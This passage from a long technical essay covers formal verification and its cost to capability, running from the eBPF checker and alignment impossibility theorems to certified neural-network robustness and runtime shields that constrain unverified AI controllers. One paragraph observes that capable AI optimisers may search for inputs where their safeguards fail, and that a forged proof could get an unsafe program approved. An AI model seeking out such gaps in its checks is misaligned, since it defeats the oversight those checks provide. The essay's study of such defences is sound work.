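The standard reply to these theorems is that engineers choose what to build. They can write programs in a form that a checker can handle and avoid writing the Goldbach program.

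One option is a programming language in which every program halts. Such a language can't express every function that a computer can always calculate. If its programs are numbered p₀, p₁, p₂, …, define f(n) = pₙ(n) + 1. A computer can always calculate f(n), because pₙ always halts, but no program in the language computes f, because f differs from each pₙ on input n. For the same reason, nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself. These limits would have little effect on most software, since a programmer can give a loop a limit so high that the program never reaches it.

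Guaranteed halting doesn't make programs easy to check. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. It halts on every input. But it obeys the rule "never output 1" exactly when M runs forever on w, so no checker can decide, for every such program, whether it obeys the rule. A useful restriction on programs must also limit what the checker has to reason about.

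One large-scale example is the checker for eBPF, a Linux feature that lets people add small programs to the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so Linux loads a program only after checking that it uses memory safely and finishes on all inputs.

To stay fast, the checker mostly tracks a range of possible values for each quantity and ignores how quantities relate to one another. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a safe program that it refuses for this reason. The program has 800 bytes of space. It first writes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes straight after them. The second write ends at byte

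u + (800 − u) = 800

at the latest. But the checker records only that u lies between 0 and 800 and that 800 − u does too. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 1,600, so it concludes that the program might overrun its space.

The checker can also reject a program because of a fault on a branch that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) presents five safe programs rejected for this reason and a low-overhead fix that gets all five accepted without changing the verdict on any of 5,563 existing tests. The checker also limits the number of instructions and branches to keep its own work manageable, and a program that exceeds these limits can still be safe.

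When the checker rejects a safe program, developers have to rewrite it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 recorded changes made for this reason. In 27 of them, developers split a program into smaller ones. In others, they rewrote code in low-level assembly language so that the checker could analyze it. The study selected only cases where the checker had rejected a safe program, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

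Many of these rejections can be avoided. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers, supplements the checker with a solver that runs outside the operating system's core. When the checker can't rule out a fault, it writes down the exact conditions under which the fault would occur. The solver then looks for a proof that these conditions are contradictory, and the core only has to check the proof. The solver can have more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody needs to trust it because a proof checker of about 5,000 lines verifies its result. With this method, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused. For the 800-byte program, the proof takes 33 steps.

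Users then have to trust only the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, including some that let it accept steps without checking them, and showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program approved. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness and runs 1.3 times as fast.

A procedure could check the 800-byte program, since even a schoolchild could verify the sum. Rice's theorem guarantees that a sound checker will refuse some safe programs, but the refusals developers complain about come mainly from keeping the checker small and fast. Better proofs can reduce the capability cost of those refusals.

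### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, make a more ambitious claim, that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. An earlier version spoke of safety instead of accuracy, and of artificial general intelligence instead of human-level reasoning. Their definitions are:

- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
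- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof uses a program that runs the system A to check whether the program itself will halt. If A outputs yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it halts at once. An accurate A can't output yes, so the program halts. People who assume that A is accurate can therefore know that the program halts, but A can't output that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

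The theorem is correct, but its definitions make it much weaker than it sounds. "Accurate" is a narrow kind of safety, since a system that always answers "don't know" is accurate, and one that gives correct instructions for a weapon can be too. "Human-level" is extremely strict, because failing to solve a single problem disqualifies a system that outperforms people on everything else.

People would fail a similar test. Suppose somebody asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both yes and no would be wrong, so she stays silent, and everyone else then knows that the right answer was no. This doesn't show that they reason better than Alice. Likewise, a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve the problem that A can't.

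For verification, the theorem means that a sound and trusted checker will fail to approve at least one program that its users can see is harmless. Pérez-Acle's q is such a program, and going without it is a negligible loss. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that general-purpose systems might run into programs that call them. That may be true, but a program causes this trouble only if it is written to contradict its checker.

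### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that as AI systems become more capable, people need stronger guarantees about them, but those guarantees become impossible to obtain. Three of the paper's five "pillars of impossibility" directly concern checking and how rare safe systems are, and each proves less than Yao claims.

The best-founded claim is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. This is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every combination of values of its variables. Every known method for doing that takes exponential time in the worst case. Yao takes a formula with m variables and defines a system that behaves safely on an m-bit input exactly when those bits make the formula true, so the system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true.

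If the formula is false for just one combination, the system fails on one input in 2ᵐ, so the proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. That limit is already smaller than one in a billion at m = 30, which is less than four characters of text, and it keeps shrinking as inputs grow. Yao says that high-stakes uses need a tolerance of about one in a billion, and that this falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof doesn't apply to that tolerance once m reaches 30. A tester who ran 4.6 billion randomly chosen inputs without a failure could be 99 per cent confident of meeting the tolerance, provided the inputs resembled those in real use.

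Another pillar of the argument is the claim that safe systems are extremely rare, about one in 2 to the power 2ᵐ. This assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe. But if a robot makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and only three affect anybody's safety, one in eight of its possible behaviours is safe. Rarity would matter little in any case, because engineers don't choose systems at random. They write working programs even though hardly any random strings of characters are working programs.

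The geometric pillar is the stronger claim that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume, and that training would therefore almost never find one. But the proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its settings. If so, a network with margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change, and the safe settings around it have a positive volume. Yao's own simulation fits this better than the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) fell below the paper's hazard threshold, when a set of zero volume should have produced none.

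### From the worst case to real systems

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Yao's hardness result among several others, but describes them all as worst-case results that don't make every restricted system hard to verify. This is right, because the results rule out a general procedure that certifies any system in any setting but leave open whether a particular system has a proof.

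*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) overlooks this distinction. It argues that any system able to carry out every computation and modify itself without limit is too expressive for an algorithm to certify its safety. But if an interpreter can run any program, including programs that rewrite themselves, and has no instruction for opening the safe, its list of instructions is enough to prove that the safe stays shut. Harm is far harder to rule out, because a system's answers can themselves do harm, but that is a problem of specification and world models.

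Yao has a better argument for taking the worst case seriously: capable AI systems are optimisers and will search for the rare situations in which their safeguards fail. This is a good reason to distrust testing, but such a search threatens proof much less, because a proof already covers every input that the world model allows. An AI system could instead write programs that are hard to verify, but a sound checker would refuse them. An adversary can get an unsafe program approved only by finding a mistake in the checker, as Cai and colleagues did, or in the specification or world model.

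The builders of a system therefore have to do most of the work, because they must produce a proof along with the system. This is feasible for a program of a few hundred lines but much harder for a large neural network. Ordinary training doesn't make a proof easier to find, and verifying even simple properties of common networks is NP-complete.

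## Neural networks built to be verified

The best measurements of capability cost come from image classifiers. Researchers have trained networks of the same design with and without verification in mind and tested them on the same images. The property they verify is narrow, but the whole field uses the same exact definition of it.

### Local robustness

Suppose the hospital robot's camera takes a picture of a person, and a neural network labels it "person". To the network, the picture is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The network is locally robust at this picture if small changes never alter the label:

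for every x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then x′ gets the same label as x

Digital pictures usually store brightness in 255 steps, so researchers write ε as 2/255 or 8/255. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. At ε = 2/255, each number can take up to five values, which allows about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants of one picture. People can hardly tell the variants apart, but for many networks an attacker can quickly compute one that the network labels differently.

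Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the proof shows only that the label stays the same under small changes to the picture. A network that confidently mistakes a person for a door may make the same mistake on every slightly changed version of that picture. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by relying on human labels, which are not available for what a robot sees in use.

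### Why exact verification is hard

Most networks in this research alternate linear steps with ReLU units. A linear step multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, and a ReLU unit, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces negative results with zero. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete.

The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the unit

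ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output y₂ adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

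*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks of this kind. The organisers know the answers to the puzzles in advance, so they can use them to catch faulty verifiers. The hardness result, like the consequences of Rice's theorem, concerns the worst case, and many real questions are easier.

### Bounding what a network can do

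Verifiers avoid trying every input by computing bounds on the output. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation:

1. Give each input number a range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and record its midpoint c and half-width r.
2. For a linear step with weights W and constants b, the new midpoints are Wc + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed.
3. For a ReLU unit, apply ReLU to both ends of the range.
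4. Repeat up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the picture is certified.

For example, if x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the midpoint of 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is 1.4 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. The result therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.9.

This is sound, but it doesn't track how quantities relate, much like the Linux checker with the 800-byte program. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both equal an input x between 0 and 1, and y = h₁ − h₂, so y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives y a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂.

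Linear bounds fix this example. They keep each quantity between two linear functions of the input, so the verifier knows that h₁ and h₂ are both x and that y = x − x = 0. A difficulty arises when the input to a ReLU unit can be either negative or positive. If z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for some α between 0 and 1. Now let x run from −1 to 1 and let h₁ and h₂ both be ReLU(x). The true y is still 0. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the best choice of α is 1/2, so the bounds on y are −1/2 and 1/2. That is better than intervals manage but still not exact.

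Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0, both units equal x, and if x ≤ 0, both equal 0. In each case y = 0, which completes the proof. The verifier splits a case further only when its bounds are too loose to settle it. With k undecided units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, so the problem is still hard in the worst case.

### What current verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 sets of problems, with 3,373 questions in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the questions (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. These examples show the range:

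| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles into a stable state |
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice meets ten set requirements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label is stable at ε = 1/255 |
| Planner for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Breaches of power and voltage limits stay small |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label is stable when one or more pixels change |

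Verification has progressed substantially since 2017, when *Reluplex* used ACAS Xu as its case study. Single questions then took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each.

The 94 per cent is a share of competition questions, which the entering teams help choose. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, since one set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Some of the properties are extremely modest. In one set, a classifier for indoor robots must give the same label when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

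The verifiers are unverified programs. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer by the competition's winner and 94 by the tool that came fourth. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, so a verdict can be wrong when two scores are almost equal. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

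### Training a network to be provable

A network can withstand attacks and still be nearly impossible to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training picture and trains the network on the changed picture. At ε = 2/255, the network correctly labelled 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures under a strong standard attack, but a verifier given ten minutes per picture could certify only 1.2 per cent of the first 500.

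Certified training puts the bound into the training itself. Adversarial training underestimates the worst case, because the search may miss the most harmful change, while interval bounds overestimate it. Most of the best current methods mix the two, for instance as

(1 − λ) × (loss on the worst change found) + λ × (loss on the interval bound)

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied λ between 0.0005 and 0.05. As λ fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

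In the interval formula, each linear step multiplies the half-widths by |W|, so large weights of either sign widen the final range. This training therefore pushes weights towards zero and discourages calculations in which two large quantities cancel. For example, the difference h₁ − h₂ is harmless in reality, but it adds 2 to the width of the range, so a network that relies on such differences scores badly. The trained network is easier to bound because it does without some of the functions an ordinary network could use.

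These loose bounds train better networks than tight ones. One explanation, which Melis and colleagues take from earlier work, is that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. Interval training also makes the intervals more accurate, because the network adapts to them.

### The cost in accuracy

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods systematically and found better settings than most earlier papers had reported. The table combines some of the best recent results. The comparison networks have the same seven-layer design, but De Palma trained them only to withstand attacks. All figures are percentages. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

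| Pictures and ε | Comparison network: ordinary accuracy | Certifiable network: ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source for the certifiable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 | 83.5 | 66.0 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 | 57.2 | 35.5 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 30.7 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3 | 28.6 | 14.1 | De Palma |

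The comparison networks are small, and adversarial training has already lowered their accuracy. Large classifiers trained without it label about 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Compared with those classifiers, a certifiable network's ordinary accuracy is about 16 points lower at the smaller ε and 42 points lower at the larger.

Part of that loss comes from making the network robust, which a developer might want to do anyway. Melis and colleagues come closest to isolating the loss from making it checkable, because they compare each certifiable network with a robust but uncertifiable one of the same design. This loss was much larger on ordinary pictures than on attacked ones. At ε = 2/255, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.7 to 79.2 per cent and accuracy under attack fell from 72.4 to 68.4 per cent, while certified accuracy rose from about zero to 65.1 per cent. At 8/255, ordinary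 accuracy fell by 19.9 points and accuracy under attack by 5.3.

Some of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy comes from the time a proof takes. Ladner and colleagues report a wider network with 85.4 per cent ordinary accuracy and 60.3 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255. On another 14.3 per cent of the pictures, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. If the network is robust on all of those, the true figure is 74.6 per cent. But verification can already take a long time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds per picture cut this to 208 hours and preserved the overall results.

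In 2021, a leading interval method reached 66.8 per cent ordinary and 52.9 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both figures have since risen by at least 13 points. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.0 per cent, and five years of work on networks of this type have added less than a point. These figures are somewhat inflated because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues got worse results when they chose settings using separate images.

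### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach builds a limit on sensitivity into the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Researchers in this area usually measure the total size of a change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), where δᵢ is the change in the i-th number. If the scores are L-Lipschitz and the top score leads the next by m, no total change smaller than

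m / (√2 · L)

can alter the label. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the network tolerates any total change below 0.35. The certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, and nobody needs a separate verifier.

Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers always gives a valid L, but if each of ten layers might double a change, the product is 1,024 and the certificate is almost useless. Designers therefore use layers that preserve length, as a rotation does. This keeps L at 1 but prevents any layer from amplifying a faint signal. It also rules out ordinary attention, the operation by which language models relate words to one another, because attention has no simple Lipschitz limit.

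*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Instead of using attention, its networks shift parts of the picture's internal representation sideways, up or down, which preserves length exactly. For comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT-large, an unconstrained classifier, has an ordinary accuracy of 88.6 per cent on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

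| Pictures and total change | Unconstrained network | LipNeXt: ordinary accuracy | LipNeXt: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | about 99 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | about 99 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 88.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 88.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two tables measure change differently, but they can be compared at one point. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 is a total change of 111/255, just above the 108/255 in this table. LipNeXt's guarantee is therefore almost as strong as the one at ε = 2/255 in the first table. Its ordinary accuracy is higher (92.7 against 83.5 per cent), but its certified accuracy is lower (55.8 against 66.0 per cent).

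On ImageNet the loss is much larger. LipNeXt falls short of BEiT-large by 32 points even at the smaller change, although it has more than six times as many parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because BEiT had the benefit of pre-training. A total change of 1 is also small. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves each colour value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. Still, accuracy is improving. At a total change of 1, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters had 18.8 per cent ordinary and 14.2 per cent certified accuracy.

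### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any design. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network label them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of votes for the winning label. The vote then can't change under any total change smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is about 1.16. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies the network might see are the same as before.

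An unmodified network classifies noisy pictures poorly, so current systems first remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier for ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used this approach to certify 71 per cent of ImageNet pictures against total changes of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 41 per cent against changes less than a third as large.

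The capability lost here is mostly speed. A certificate typically takes 10,000 noisy copies, so a robot that processed ten pictures a second would have to run both networks 100,000 times a second. The guarantee is also statistical, because the true share p is estimated from a sample. In that system, the chance of a mistaken certificate is at most 1 in 1,000. Larger guarantees need more noise, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model's errors then reduce accuracy.

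### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

Some limits on verification come from the method of proof. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove. They also prove that for any radius α below 1, there is a set of roughly 1/α points, spaced 2 apart, for which interval analysis can't verify robust classification by any network with one hidden layer. The neighbourhoods of these points don't overlap, so the task itself allows robust classification. The theorems explain why interval training might stall, but they don't apply to verifiers that split cases.

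A more worrying argument is that the conflict between robustness and accuracy lies in the data. Tsipras and colleagues argued along these lines in 2019. Suppose one strong feature gives the right label 95 per cent of the time, and 100 weak features each average +0.3 for one label and −0.3 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift each of them by 0.6 can reverse the average, making the classifier nearly always wrong. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95 per cent.

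Real pictures may contain many such faint features, and ordinary networks probably use them. But people label pictures correctly despite changes this small, so an accurate and robust classifier is possible in principle. It is still unknown whether a network can learn to be one from the available data.

More data and better training can both raise certified and ordinary accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added artificially generated pictures to the training data of a 256-million-parameter network, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of size 108/255 rose from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent, and its ordinary accuracy from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent. Without the extra pictures, the larger of two networks had better ordinary accuracy but worse certified accuracy at 108/255, because it overfitted. Kaulen and colleagues retuned one of the older training methods, which raised its ordinary accuracy at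 ε = 2/255 from 67.6 to 76.3 per cent and its certified accuracy from 57.1 to 60.9 per cent.

At ε = 8/255, ReLU networks have been stuck at a certified accuracy of about 35 per cent. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded design, reaches 40.4 per cent, so that limit comes from the type of network. Even the uncertifiable network that Melis and colleagues used for comparison classified only 42.0 per cent of images correctly under attack. Most of the shortfall at this size of change would therefore remain even if verifiability required no loss of accuracy, because nobody has managed to train a small network that is robust enough.

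### Networks designed to be understood

Some researchers try to build networks whose workings people can read. This might eventually give a verifier something more meaningful to check than local robustness, which doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task.

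The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the model used it. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

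Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. They also tried to avoid this extra computation by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps ("bridges") that translate between the two at each layer. People could then study the sparse model, which is easier to read, to learn about the ordinary one, though this would not guarantee anything about the ordinary model.

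A readable circuit does not prove how the network will behave. The researchers found each circuit by testing it on examples of one task, and the rest of the network may interfere on other inputs. A verifier would have to bound that interference for every allowed input. Sparsity should make this easier, because a zero weight adds nothing to the width of an interval, but none of these results includes such a bound.

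### The distance to language models

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, about 13 million times as many. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies, found that scaling formal methods to large and complex models remains a problem, and listed language models as a subject for future research.

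Defining what to verify may be harder than scaling verification up. Local robustness compares an image with slightly altered versions of it, but text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Researchers have mostly used synonyms instead. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), for example, bounds how much a text classifier's output can change when words in a document are replaced with synonyms. A similar proof for a chatbot would show that its answer to a known question survives rewording. It wouldn't show that the answer was harmless, or cover questions unlike the ones tested. Those guarantees would require a formal definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has.

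The competition's closest thing to a safety property for chatbots is a set of 1,080 questions about recognising certain requests, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides whether it is such a request. The verifier checks whether the classifier's decision stays the same throughout a box drawn around the numbers for rewordings of a known sentence. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, which may turn a new rewording into numbers outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. The researchers who proposed the questions suggest using verified classifiers of this size to filter what reaches a larger model that nobody can verify.

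## Unverified models inside checked limits

Putting a small verified filter in front of a large unverified model is one case of a more general design, in which engineers verify only the component that limits what the capable model can do. The hospital could let any neural network drive its robot, as long as a checked component can block or replace each command before it reaches the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned controllers, recommends such limits because realistic systems can't yet be completely verified.

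A proof about the limit also still holds when the model changes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimated how much road testing it would take to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and a self-driving car should arguably be 1,000 times safer. Testing that claim would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever the planning software changed. A proof about a limit doesn't depend on the planning software, so the company could retrain the software every week without redoing the proof. The drawback is that the car can't make any good manoeuvres that the limit blocks.

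### Shields

A shield blocks or replaces an agent's actions when they could break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and find the states from which the agent can follow the rule forever.

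Suppose the hospital robot is heading for a closed door. At each step it can raise, keep or lower its speed by one, up to a maximum of three, and it then moves that many cells. It must never hit the door. The computation runs as follows:

1. Mark a state as losing if every available action causes a collision. At speed 2 with no free cells left, the robot can only slow to speed 1, which takes it into the door.
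2. Mark a state as losing if every available action leads to a collision or to a losing state. At speed 3 with two free cells, keeping speed hits the door, and slowing to 2 uses up both cells.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that lead to another remaining state.

The robot needs three free cells at speed 3, one at speed 2 and none at speed 1. With five free cells and a speed of 2, it may keep its speed or slow down but not accelerate, because accelerating would leave it at speed 3 with only two free cells.

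Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model. A crude model can still make the shield very conservative. In their water-tank example, the shield sometimes stops the controller from closing the inlet because the tank might run dry, although the real water level might not have fallen.

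In most published tests, a shield leaves the agent's reward unchanged or increases it, although one would expect some loss. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without shields in small grid worlds. The table shows its results alongside some earlier ones.

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive around a block | Reward rises, but the car still crashes at the end of training | Learns faster and never crashes | Alshiekh and colleagues |
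| Keep a water tank from emptying or overflowing | Finds the best policy | Finds it much sooner | Alshiekh and colleagues |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Normal score | Same score, with no violations | Alshiekh and colleagues |
| Cross a slippery grid with lava | Reasonable reward, with violations throughout training | High reward early, with few violations | *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* |
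| Reach a goal while avoiding an opponent | Reward stays low, and the opponent keeps catching the agent | Soon reaches the goal and keeps avoiding the opponent | *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* |

The shield speeds up learning because it contains knowledge the agent would otherwise have to gain by crashing. When the shield corrects an action, the agent can also learn from both the rejected action and its replacement. A heavy penalty for violations was a poor substitute for the shield. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent trained with such a penalty never reached the top reward.

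These comparisons make shields look somewhat better than they are. In most of the tasks a violation also loses reward, so an agent that avoids violations almost automatically scores better. A shield would compare less well in a task where breaking the rule increases reward. Even in these experiments shielding sometimes limited performance, since in another grid world only one of the shielded variants found the best route.

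The advantage also shrinks as the agent gets more data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones with small datasets and about the same with large ones. In one test, the average of the worst 1 per cent of shielded results was better than the average of all unshielded results.

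A shield needs a model, which may be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the model from data and builds a shield that allows for a range of possible values for each probability. The shield guarantees safety with high confidence and restricts the agent less as the data improve. Shields that use only a single best estimate of each probability could allow safety violations.

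### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind needs a finite list of states, but the speed and position of a real robot vary continuously. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory of a method that suits such systems. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The controller may then use only commands for which

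dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. (The general version replaces αh with any suitable increasing function of h.) Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it. A filter takes whatever command the unverified model issues and substitutes the closest command that satisfies the inequality.

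Let h be the robot's distance from the closed door in metres. As the robot approaches at speed v, dh/dt is −v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away.

To follow the limit down from 1.5 metres per second, the robot must decelerate at αv = 1.5 metres per second squared, but its brakes can manage only 1. The designer therefore has to reduce α to 2/3, which makes the filter start slowing the robot 2.25 metres from the door, although full braking would stop it in 1.125 metres. A function based on the true braking distance would remove the need to slow so early, but such functions are hard to compute for machines with many interacting parts and limited controls.

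### Backup controllers

The Simplex architecture avoids that computation by relying on a simple manoeuvre that engineers already trust. An unverified controller runs the system until a monitor detects that a violation is imminent and switches to a verified backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from flying into the ground. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. The monitor has to switch while the manoeuvre can still succeed, so it must look ahead, as the shield does.

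How much performance this design loses depends on how often the backup takes over and for how long. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Their version returns control to the neural controller once the danger has passed, and retrains that controller while the system runs. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) shows that a backup can seriously degrade performance. It reduces the loss by training the main controller on the backup's interventions, so that the controller runs into the verified limit less often while the limit itself stays the same.

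Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, combined a backup manoeuvre with barrier functions on a modified F-16 fighter. Their backup was a level 180-degree turn. The system repeatedly simulated that turn from the aircraft's current state and took the smallest safety margin along the way as h. It then mixed the two sets of commands:

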